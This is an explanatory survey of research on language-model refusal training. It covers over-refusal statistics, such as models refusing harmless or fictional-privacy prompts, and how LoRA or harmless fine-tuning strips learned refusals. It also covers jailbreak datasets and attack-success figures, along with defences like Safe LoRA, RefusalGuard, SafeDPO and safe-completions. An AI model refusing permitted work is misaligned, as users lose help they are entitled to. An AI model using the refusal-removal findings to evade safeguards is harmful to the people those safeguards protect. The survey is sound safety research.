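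A refusal that looks like a mistake may also reflect company policy. GPT-4 fully refused 13 of 25 XSTest questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. Röttger and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may accept such errors to make the model very careful with real people's data.

Even when a model refuses without a system prompt, the refusal may come from another stage of training, such as reinforcement learning, which caused heavy over-refusal in Xue and colleagues' experiment. Röttger and colleagues suspected that words like "killing" had appeared mostly in harmful requests in Llama 2's safety data, but they couldn't check because they didn't have access to the data.

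To attribute refusals to the pairs, researchers must train the same starting model at least twice, change only the pairs, and test both versions under the same conditions. Several experiments have made this kind of comparison for refusal examples in general. Bianchi and colleagues changed the number of examples, *Refuse without Refusal* changed the wording of the answers, and Xue and colleagues changed the harmless examples that accompany the refusals. But these studies relied mainly on SFT, so they can't show what the rejected answer in a pair contributes.

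The best evidence on how actual preference pairs affect over-refusal comes from removing or relabelling some of them and retraining. Chehbouni and colleagues did this by leaving out prompts with identity terms, and Goodfire did it with OLMo 2. A good comparison also needs a model trained with the same number of randomly chosen pairs removed.

Comparing a model before and after DPO gives weaker evidence. Zbib and colleagues' results show how a whole set of harmful and harmless pairs changed refusal rates, but not which pairs were responsible. Differences in test results between finished models from different companies can't be attributed to the pairs, because the models also differ in nearly everything else.

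Goodfire's experiment required OLMo 2's preference pairs and a copy of the model from before DPO. Outsiders have neither for Claude, GPT or Gemini, so only their developers could run such an experiment on them.

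## Why LoRA fine-tuning removes learned refusals so easily

Anyone with a model's weights can train it further and see whether its refusals survive, whereas retraining it on altered preference pairs requires the original data. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed that cheap LoRA training could lower a large chat model's refusal rate to about 1% while preserving its general abilities. They intended to remove the refusals, but fine-tuning on harmless data for ordinary purposes can weaken them too. These results don't establish that such models never learned much about harm.

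### Which harmless training weakens refusals

The largest test, a November 2026 study by Cao and colleagues, covered 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They used LoRA to train seven of the models, which have 8 to 32 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets, and repeated each combination with three random seeds. The other 33 came from the eighth model, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token, and from full fine-tuning of two of the first seven. A judge model then labelled each version's answers to 288 harmful requests.

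Refusal weakened in 84 versions, meaning that their compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows that 57 of these were LoRA versions of the first seven models.

| Training data | Versions with weakened refusal, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, general instructions | 21 |
| Dolly, general instructions | 18 |
| Code-Alpaca, programming instructions | 15 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3 |
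| MedQA, medical exam questions | 0 |

All three GSM8K cases were versions of OLMo-2-13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points. Chance also affected compliance, since versions that differed only in their random seed had rates up to 26 points apart.

Instruction datasets contain answers to many kinds of requests, so they may teach a model to start answering whatever the user asks. A mathematics dataset would teach this only for mathematics problems. Cao and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the OLMo result doesn't fit it well.

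LoRA fine-tuning takes less compute, but it doesn't seem to be especially bad for refusals. After full fine-tuning on the three instruction datasets, versions of Llama-3.1-8B complied with 54% to 84% of the harmful requests, compared with 34% to 59% after LoRA. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) also found that LoRA protected refusals somewhat when there was little training data, but less so as the amount grew. In its experiments, harmless examples weakened refusal to a similar degree whether they were chosen at random or because their gradients conflicted most or least with safety.

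Cao and colleagues found the same weakness in Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with SFT and DPO, and in Gemma 3, which Google trained with distillation (imitating a stronger model) and reinforcement learning. So the weakness isn't specific to preference pairs either.

### What a probe shows about harm

Cao and colleagues used linear probes, which multiply each entry of a model's activations by a fixed weight and add up the results. They chose weights that gave high scores to 432 harmful requests and low scores to 432 harmless ones, then reused the same weights on the fine-tuned versions. This is a stricter test than fitting new probes, which could have detected the information even if fine-tuning had changed how it was stored.

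They measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests as

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

where $\mu$ is a group's average score and $s$ is the typical spread within a group. At the last token of the request, every version kept between 97% and 113% of the original separation. That includes a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, where the model computes the first token of its reply, versions that still refused kept a median of 87%, compared with the 38% mentioned earlier for those with weakened refusal.

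This second measurement closely tracks the model's behavior, even for single requests. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 the average harmful one, the harmful requests that weakened models complied with had a median position of 0.95 at the end of the request but 0.39 just before the answer. The harmful requests they still refused were at 0.62 just before the answer. The change also came early. In the LoRA runs that ended with weakened refusal, about half of the separation had disappeared after 200 training examples, when compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

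A high $d'$ means that the activations contain something that separates these two sets of requests, but it may not be information about harm. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and most of the harmless ones from Dolly, so a probe could partly rely on style or subject. Cao and colleagues checked this with XSTest's safe and unsafe prompts, which have similar wording, and the weakened versions kept a median of 96% of the separation at the end of the request.

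The results were less clear for requests from new sources. The next table shows how many of these requests the probes flagged as harmful in the models before fine-tuning.

| Requests | Flagged at the end of the request | Flagged just before the answer |
|---|---|---|
| New harmful requests | 27–51% | 97–99% |
| OR-Bench hard subset (harmless) | 1–6% | 47–83% |

Just before the answer, the probe seems to detect whether the model is inclined to refuse, since it flags many harmless prompts that models often refuse. At the end of the request, it rarely flags those prompts, but it misses around half or more of the new harmful requests. A badly placed threshold may explain some of the misses, because the probe still ranked most harmful requests above ordinary ones. On these new requests, the weakened versions kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request, so fine-tuning left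 most of the information about harm intact.

Models may have learned to recognize harm mainly from ordinary text rather than from safety training. Cao and colleagues cite work that detected harmfulness from the activations of base models, which have had no safety training. Refusal training would then have taught the models how to respond to harm they could already recognize.

Changing a model's activations can show what information the model uses, which probes can't do. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) identified one direction in the activations for harmfulness and another for refusal, then added each while the model was running. Adding the harmfulness direction could make the model treat a harmless instruction as harmful. They report that adding the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal directly, without changing the model's judgment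 about harm.

A model's refusals therefore don't always match its internal classification of harm. In a LessWrong summary of the work, the researchers note that a model may internally classify an instruction as harmless and still refuse it, as happens in many cases of over-refusal. Cao and colleagues' weakened models do the opposite, complying with instructions they internally classify as harmful. Zhao and colleagues had already seen a version of this when they found that training models to comply with harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness direction.

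### Why a small change is enough

If refusal depends largely on one direction, a very small LoRA correction can affect it. At rank 1, the two LoRA matrices are a column $b$ and a row $a^\top$, and their effect on an activation $h$ is

$$(b a^\top) h = (a \cdot h)\, b$$

The dot product $a \cdot h$ measures how much of one feature is present, and the correction adds the direction $b$ in proportion. Such a correction in a suitable layer could strengthen or weaken refusal for many requests at once.

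Guo and colleagues tried to measure how concentrated refusal is in the weights. They computed the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of the desired answer for 100 examples and averaged the products:

$$F = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the empirical Fisher matrix, measures how sensitive the answers are to a weight change in the most sensitive direction. Before safety training, that direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity when the desired answers were refusals, and 27% when they were answers to science questions. Refusal therefore depended on fewer directions, although this is only a difference of degree.

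After safety training and then fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue for refusals rose 11.2-fold in one of the last layer's weight matrices, compared with 1.2-fold for science questions. Guo and colleagues regard this increase as the mechanism behind the loss of refusals, but it could also be a consequence of that loss. The gradient of a refusal's log-probability is close to zero when the model is almost certain to refuse, and it grows as the refusal becomes less likely.

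In another measurement, which is easier to interpret, they converted the activations at each layer into scores for possible first tokens. After harmless fine-tuning, the scores of refusal tokens still rose in the later layers, but those of compliant tokens rose earlier and ended up higher. The model still had a tendency to refuse, but its tendency to comply was stronger.

Removing a refusal may take only a small change in the model's token scores. Suppose a model begins its answer with a refusal token 95% of the time and a compliant token 5% of the time. If fine-tuning shifts the gap between the two scores by 3 points toward the compliant token, the odds of refusal fall from 19 to 1 by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$, and the refusal token's probability drops to 49%. A model that always picks the most likely token would then switch from refusing every time to complying every time.

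The first token matters this much because safety training often changes little beyond the first few tokens of the answer, as *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found. Once those tokens change, the rest of the answer tends to follow from them, as with the stock openings described earlier. The paper therefore proposed a loss that limits how much fine-tuning changes the early tokens.

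Preference training can affect tokens further into the answer. Kumar and colleagues measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. A version of DPO that presents the pairs in stages suppressed these answers about three times as much in total as standard DPO did. Between tokens 20 and 100, the average suppression was 9.0 with the staged version and 3.3 with standard DPO. This may be one advantage of having a rejected answer, since SFT on refusals never trains directly on the later tokens of a harmful answer. The staged version also held up better when an attacker wrote the start of the answer, but that does not necessarily help refusals survive later fine-tuning.

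A model's activations also still contain information about harm after it has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of harmful answers and examined the activations at those tokens. Harmfulness was easy to detect there, and became easier to detect the further the answer had progressed. It was much harder to detect at the answer's ordinary tokens, so a model can have this information without using it as it writes.

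In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the weights of Qwen3-8B while fine-tuning it on 5,000 Dolly examples. They compared the weights' movement with two reference changes, one from DPO on safety pairs and one from SFT on unsafe answers. The weights moved steadily in the direction of the unsafe answers and hardly at all along the DPO direction, so fine-tuning doesn't simply reverse safety training. A safety score fell only from about 5 to 4 while the weights were moving fastest, then dropped below 1 as they slowed.

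Wang and colleagues call the first of these a "danger" direction. But Dolly and the unsafe data both train the model to answer directly, so some of the overlap may reflect that rather than danger. Like Cao and colleagues, they found that the internal change comes before most of the change in behavior.

### Installing refusals with LoRA

The same argument implies that a small correction should be able to add refusals as well as remove them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on three models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. They used SFT to train the models on DirectRefusal, the dataset of nearly identical refusals mentioned earlier. LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did. Full fine-tuning clearly weakened their reasoning, but with LoRA their results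 in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the original models.

On the 14-billion-parameter model, a rank of 1 was enough. The correction worked best in the middle third of the layers. This fits Cao and colleagues' measurements, in which versions with weakened refusal began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. Guo and colleagues emphasize the final layer more, because replacing its activations had the largest effect on whether the model refused. But those activations almost completely determine the first token, so replacing them would almost certainly have a large effect whichever layers determine refusal.

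Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the advantage of LoRA with a simplified linear model. Suppose the new task needs a correction of rank $r_{\text{new}}$ and the developer uses a higher rank $r$. Under their assumptions, the damage to the old ability is at most about

$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{d_{\text{old}}}$$

where $d_{\text{old}}$ is roughly the number of directions on which the old ability depends and $C$ is the scale of the loss if the model forgets it completely. With seven ranks too many, the limit is 6% of $C$ if $d_{\text{old}}$ is 118.5, and 45% if it is 15.5 (two of the values in their simulations). A simple habit such as refusing should therefore fit into a small correction, and a complex ability such as reasoning should survive it.

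One failure gives the prediction some support. When the researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model without special reasoning training, LoRA no longer gave a good compromise between safety and usefulness. They suggest that following instructions depends on fewer directions than reasoning does, but they didn't measure this, and the model was also much smaller than the others.

These experiments show that refusing can be simple to add, but they give little evidence of how well the models chose what to refuse. The safety tests contained only harmful requests, and the other tests were mathematics, science and programming problems, so a model that refused any request that sounded alarming would have done well on both.

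### Two ways to protect refusals

If fine-tuning weakens refusal by changing a few directions, a developer could try to protect those directions. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this after training. It needs the weights of a chat model and its base model, but no extra data.

1. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. The difference $V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{base}}$ contains what the model learned in chat and safety training.
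2. Multiply the LoRA correction $\Delta W$ by $C = VV^\top / \lVert V \rVert_F$, where $\lVert V \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $V$. This favors the parts of the correction that lie in directions where chat training changed the weights most.
3. Compare $\Delta W$ with $C\Delta W$ using cosine similarity. If the similarity is below a threshold, use $C\Delta W$ in that layer. Otherwise keep the original correction.

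The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on harmless data. GPT-4 rated harmfulness from 1 to 5, and an attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Model | Task score | Harmfulness | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General instructions (Alpaca), scored from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench** | | | |
| Original | 6.31 | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| LoRA | 5.06 | 2.25 | 86.7% |
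| Safe LoRA | 5.62 | 1.09 | 6.7% |
| **Dialogue summaries, scored by overlap with reference summaries** | | | |
| Original | 34.0% | 1.06 | 3.0% |
| LoRA | 49.6% | 1.27 | 9.7% |
| Safe LoRA | 51.0% | 1.06 | 3.9% |

Safe LoRA restored nearly all of the original safety in both cases, and the model kept what it had learned about summarizing. The 86.7% figure probably exaggerates the danger, because an average harmfulness of 2.25 means many of the answers without a refusal phrase weren't very harmful. The effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca also depended on the model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with a sensible learning rate, it raised the rate of successful attacks by only about three points.

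It is less clear why the method works. Hsu and colleagues present step 2 as a fast approximation of an exact projection, $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$. For a square matrix of full rank, this formula equals the identity matrix, so it would leave the correction unchanged. Yet they report good safety scores with the exact projection, so either $V$ did not have full rank or rounding errors played a part. The fast version changes the size of the correction, so some of the benefit may come from weakening the fine-tuning in the affected layers. Shrinking the correction in those layers by the same amount, without using $V$, would be a simple test.

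*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) protects refusal during training. It leaves the model's weights fixed and trains small modules that edit the model's activations, so it is used instead of LoRA.

1. In the original model, find a few directions in the activations that control refusal. If the columns of a matrix $R$ hold these directions, $P = RR^\top$ extracts the part of any activation that lies along them.
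2. Train the modules on the new task. Each one changes an activation $h$ into $\tilde{h}$.
3. Add a penalty for the part of each change that lies along the refusal directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \lVert P(\tilde{h} - h) \rVert^2$$

The full loss averages the penalty over the edited tokens and sums it over layers. If a module moves an activation by 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units in an unrelated one, the penalty is 9 before multiplying by $\lambda$, and the 4 units do not add to it.

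Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after training on three harmless datasets. The ranges cover three tests with harmful requests.

| Training data | Successful attacks, LoRA | Successful attacks, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34–39% | 3.5–5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| MedQA | 33–38% | 4–5.2% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| OpenOrca, general instructions | 34.5–39.5% | 4.8–5.5% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

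RefusalGuard prevented most of the attacks that otherwise succeeded and lowered accuracy by about two points. The LoRA figures conflict with those of Cao and colleagues, who trained the same model on GSM8K and MedQA and found that it then complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. Both studies used requests from AdvBench. Longer training or different settings could explain the gap, but it is odd that three such different datasets weakened refusals almost equally here.

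The harm ratings are also less favorable to RefusalGuard than the attack rates. After GSM8K training with RefusalGuard, only 3.5% of AdvBench attacks succeeded, yet 24% of the answers received a top or near-top harm rating, compared with 42% after LoRA. These two measures are hard to reconcile. By the ratings, RefusalGuard still helped, but much less than the table suggests.

A separate experiment gives better evidence for the penalty because it compares the same method with and without it. Before training, 7% of attacks on the Llama model succeeded. Training without the penalty raised the attack success rate to 41%, with a task score of 0.781. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the rate was 12%, with a task score of 0.772, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ it stayed at 7% while the task score fell to 0.749. So protecting a few directions prevented most of the damage, and the new task depended very little on them.

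### Does easy removal mean shallow learning?

Refusals may be easy to remove because the model has learned well which requests are harmful, but the connection between recognizing harm and refusing is weak. The probe results favor this explanation over the possibility that the model never learned which requests are harmful, at least for the models and requests in Cao and colleagues' study.

Refusals may also be unusually fragile. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless examples, models gave unsafe answers to as many as 85.7% of harmful requests, while accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell by only about 10%. This comparison is a little unfair because a model learns most of its science from a huge amount of text before any chat training. Ordinary instruction data doesn't contradict that knowledge, but it does contradict refusing, since every example shows the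 model answering.

A fairer comparison is with another habit that models learn late in training, such as writing out their reasoning before they answer. Cao and colleagues incidentally tested this habit when they fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The original model completed its reasoning for 249 of 288 harmful requests. After training on instruction data with direct answers, it did so in at most 50 of 676 answers, and in eight of the nine runs in at most 17. This habit is unrelated to safety, but the model lost it about as easily as models lose refusals. Both habits depend on how the model begins its answer, and the answers in the new data always began differently. This is only one model, but the result suggests that refusals are fragile because of the kind of behavior they are, and that safety data need not be the cause.

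Refusals are also easy to restore. Guo and colleagues did so with a few safety examples, and starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the rate of unsafe answers without any training. They take this as a sign that the model still represents harm internally. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the probes, because a refusal phrase would also make a model decline many harmless requests.

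The weak connection creates a problem for developers who want to reduce over-refusal. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Offset Learning* that training a model not to refuse harmless requests can also weaken its justified refusals.

*HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that strengthens the connection between the harmfulness and refusal directions, in both the request and the answer, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. If refusals disappear mainly because this connection is weak, models trained this way should also keep more of their refusals after a customer fine-tunes them on a dataset like Alpaca.

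## Training data that asks for more than a refusal

Developers can also try to tie refusals more closely to harm by changing the training data or the reward. Each method in this section makes at least one shortcut less useful, such as reacting to alarming words or always preferring a refusal.

### Matched harmful and harmless requests

The most direct change is to pair harmful requests with harmless ones that share their wording. Here is an invented set of four preference pairs:

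| Request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| How can I track the election? | Suggests sources for live results | Refuses |
| How can I track my neighbor's phone? | Refuses | Explains how |
| How can I fix my neighbor's phone? | Gives repair tips | Refuses |
| How can I fix the election? | Refuses | Explains how |

"Track", "fix", "election" and "phone" each appear in one harmless and one harmful request, so no single one of these words identifies the harmful requests. Refusals are chosen in two pairs and rejected in two, so a general preference for refusing doesn't help either.

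Suppose a model's margin in favor of refusing is a constant $c$ plus a separate score for each of these words. To rank the two harmful requests correctly, it needs

$$c + s_{\text{track}} + s_{\text{phone}} > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad c + s_{\text{fix}} + s_{\text{election}} > 0$$

To rank the two harmless ones correctly, it needs

$$c + s_{\text{track}} + s_{\text{election}} < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad c + s_{\text{fix}} + s_{\text{phone}} < 0$$

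Adding the first two conditions makes $2c$ plus all four word scores positive, but adding the last two makes the same total negative. No choice of scores can therefore satisfy all four, and the average loss can't fall below 0.693, its value at the start of DPO. To get a lower loss, the model has to use what the words mean together.

The trained model could still memorize the four combinations, so a real dataset would need many such sets, with others held back for testing. The same model should also write both answers in each pair, because otherwise differences in style could reveal the label.

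Reversing the labels on harmless prompts isn't enough if the dataset has far more of one kind of prompt than the other. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, 91% of the Apertus pairs come from harmless prompts, so a model that always preferred the helpful answer would rank those pairs correctly.

The largest public test of matched data used SFT. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 requests with answers. It contains about 50,000 plain harmful requests and as many harmless ones that use similar words or discuss sensitive topics. Another 83,000 are jailbreaks, meaning harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. The last 79,000 look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. For example, one uses coded language and fictional rules to ask why left-handed people face discrimination.

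The researchers took the disguises from real chat logs and had language models apply two to seven of them to each plain request. They then trained Llama-2-7B on 300,000 general examples, with refusals removed, plus different parts of WildJailbreak.

| Safety data added | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak-style prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
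| All four types | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests only | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Plain requests only | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Plain harmful requests only | 58.2% | 2.0% | 10.4% |
| Jailbreak-style requests only | 2.5% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

Without harmless examples, the model learned to treat the jailbreak style itself as a reason to refuse. Adding them cut needless refusals of jailbreak-style prompts from 54.4% to 1.6%, while successful jailbreaks rose by only 1.5 points. XSTest barely detected the problem because its prompts are short and direct, so a developer who relied on it alone would have concluded that training on harmful requests had almost no downside.

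The first two test sets came from the same process as the training data, so the results might be worse elsewhere. The researchers also tried jailbreaks from another collection, and 66% of these attacks succeeded with no safety data, 37% after training on harmful requests only, and 14% after training on all four types. The harmless examples therefore seem to have improved the model's defenses too, although the full mixture may also have contained more safety data.

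The main drawback is the data required. The researchers used 200,000 extra examples, most of them written by OpenAI's models. When they trained instead on the preferred answers from older public datasets such as Helpful and Harmless, 66% of harmful HarmBench requests succeeded, compared with 59% with no safety data and 3% with WildJailbreak. They suspect that a preferred answer is often only better than its alternative, not necessarily good, which fits the audit of Helpful and Harmless.

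### Mixing safe and unsafe requests in DPO

Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) seem to recommend the opposite in their study of DPO, *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*. They mixed safety pairs with general preference pairs in several proportions, and every mixture left the models easier to attack than safety pairs alone did. They advise against including safe requests.

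The evidence doesn't support such general advice. The safe pairs came from a general collection and had no connection to the harmful requests, so they could dilute the training without teaching the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The researchers also judged the mixtures only by attack success, which can't show whether the model handled harmless requests any better.

Their other results show why a developer might want that benefit. After DPO on nearly 4,000 safety pairs, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct refused more than 20% of the safe prompts in OR-Bench. With 50,000 training examples, the 8-billion-parameter version refused up to 70% of the prompts in OR-Bench's hard subset. Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate, however, stayed stable even with 100,000 examples.

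Training on safety pairs alone did work well against unfamiliar attacks. The researchers tested only topics and attack styles left out of training, and attack success fell by 10% to 30%. The estimated computing cost was $3 for the small models and $20 for the large ones. Other models wrote the chosen answers and the model being trained wrote the rejected ones, the same arrangement that failed in Wang and colleagues' experiments. But here the researchers had checked that every chosen answer was safe and every rejected one unsafe, which may matter more than who wrote the answers.

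DPO can also reduce over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model trained with SFT to refuse in Hausa also refused 40.5% of harmless prompts. Adding DPO cut this to 11.0%, and the model still refused every harmful test prompt. The paper attributes the improvement to DPO widening the gap between a preferred refusal and a rejected compliant answer. That alone would not make the model refuse fewer harmless prompts, so the cause remains unclear.

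### Scoring the answer instead of the request

Even perfectly matched pairs present refusing and complying as the only options, but some requests have a better answer between the two. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers.

One example is a request for help setting off a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks. OpenAI's earlier model o3, which had learned to either comply or refuse, gave full technical details when the request read like an engineering problem. It refused a second version that began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance", although both versions asked for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the specifications in the first version, pointed to safety standards and licensed professionals, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

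The training has two stages. In SFT, the model learns to reason about a written safety policy and then choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a reason and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety $s$ from 0 to 1 and another scores its helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

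An answer can count as helpful because it does what the user asked or because it offers useful alternatives. With invented scores for the pyrogen request, the rule might work like this:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full specifications | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with reasons and safe alternatives | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
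| General answer with slightly too much detail | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.56 |

A stock refusal now gets very little reward, so the model can't do well by refusing everything. But the last row shows a weakness in the rule, which can reward a mildly unsafe answer more than a completely safe one. The rule therefore trades safety against helpfulness, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the policy as a strict limit.

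To measure the effect, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users and had a reasoning model judge the answers. The new training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. Safety stayed about the same for clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, except for a small decline on malicious prompts about illegal activity.

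Among safe answers, helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4 rose slightly for harmless and unclear prompts and by more than a point for malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety information scores 2, so any model that adds safety information to its refusals will score higher.

Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy compared the two models' answers to the 2,000 prompts most likely to show whether an answer could help someone break the law. They judged 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%. They also gave the new model's answers the lowest safety rating a third less often.

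The remaining failures were also milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled models also shifted toward milder failures, and that comparison is more informative because GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than their safety training.

Testing on real users' prompts is more realistic than using a benchmark, but Yuan and colleagues didn't hold out whole topics or attack styles, so the study provides little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of request. The method also takes a lot of work and computation, since it needs detailed policies, two reward models and reinforcement learning.

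OpenAI seems to have kept the approach, though its later reports are vague. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the safety measures as similar to those for earlier models in the series. In September 2026, OpenAI credited GPT-6 Astra with improvements in "safely completing unsafe requests", a phrase close to the method's name. The training still includes ordinary refusals. According to OpenAI, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

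### Letting safety labels overrule preferences

OpenAI's method requires reinforcement learning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, a method from LG AI Research, instead change the pairs before an almost ordinary round of DPO. They start with helpfulness preferences and a separate label that marks each answer as safe or unsafe. Three rules then apply:

1. If the preferred answer is safe, keep the pair.
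2. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them.
3. If both answers are unsafe, drop the pair.

Under these rules, the request for a senator's address produces a pair with the refusal as the chosen response, even though giving the address would be more helpful. No pair trains the model to prefer an unsafe answer, so the helpfulness and harmlessness labels no longer conflict, even without a separate cost model.

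The loss adds one term to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)} - (h^- - h^+)\Delta\right)$$

Here $h$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one, and $\Delta$ is a margin that the developer sets. The extra term is zero when both answers are safe. When the rejected answer is unsafe, the pair keeps much of its influence until the model favors the safe answer by more than $\Delta$. With $\Delta = 5$, such a pair starts with a loss of 5.01 instead of 0.69 and a gradient about twice as large.

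Kim and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best possible model gives unsafe answers zero probability for any value of $\Delta$. Real training doesn't reach that ideal, and the loss depends only on a difference between log ratios, so it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. On test prompts from the same dataset, a cost model rated about 97% of its answers safe. Results were similar for models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. The next table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's results on XSTest, which comes from a different source.

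| Training | Safe answers to unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused, fully or partly |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness labels | 14.5% | 0% |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred answer is unsafe | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO on harmlessness labels | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues' method | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

The second row shows that removing bad pairs helps little. Most of the benefit seems to come from swapping them, because the share of safe answers was also high in the main tests with $\Delta = 0$.

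SafeDPO's drawback is the 12.4% over-refusal rate in the last column. Swapping removes the contradictory labels but makes favoring refusals a more reliable shortcut, because a refusal is now preferred every time it is paired with an unsafe answer. Only pairs of two safe answers can teach the model that a helpful reply is better than a refusal. The SafeDPO paper instead attributes the over-refusal to the strict safety constraint, which may make the model careful whenever a harmless prompt resembles an unsafe one. Both explanations could be right, and adding matched harmless pairs would be a simple way to test mine against the paper's.

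Human judges rated SafeDPO and Safe RLHF almost equally, at 0.94 and 0.93 for safety and 0.50 each for helpfulness. A model trained only with SFT scored 0.43 for safety but 0.87 for helpfulness. GPT-4 had rated SafeDPO the most helpful, so it may have confused safety with helpfulness. SafeDPO's practical advantage over Safe RLHF is therefore mostly simplicity, since it needs no reward model and has only one extra setting to tune.

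### Imitation, reasoning and preferences compared

SafeDPO doesn't ask a model to explain why an answer is unsafe. In September 2026, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* compared training on explanations with ordinary SFT and with a preference method. The researchers started from the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B and trained each in three ways:

- SFT on 16,000 ordinary Alpaca prompts and 4,000 safety prompts.
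- SFT on the same prompts, with GPT-4o's reasoning about whether the request is harmful placed before each answer.
- Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which combines SFT on the chosen answer with a term that raises its odds relative to the rejected one. Unlike DPO, it needs no reference model.

The paper describes the training data as matched across methods, but ORPO requires a rejected answer for each prompt, so its training set of 11,179 prompts can't have included all the Alpaca examples. Some of the differences between ORPO and the other methods may come from the data.

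| Model and training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeeded | StrongREJECT attacks that succeeded | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | |
| SFT | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| SFT with reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | | | |
| SFT | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| SFT with reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| ORPO | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
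| **Qwen3-8B** | | | |
| SFT | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| SFT with reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

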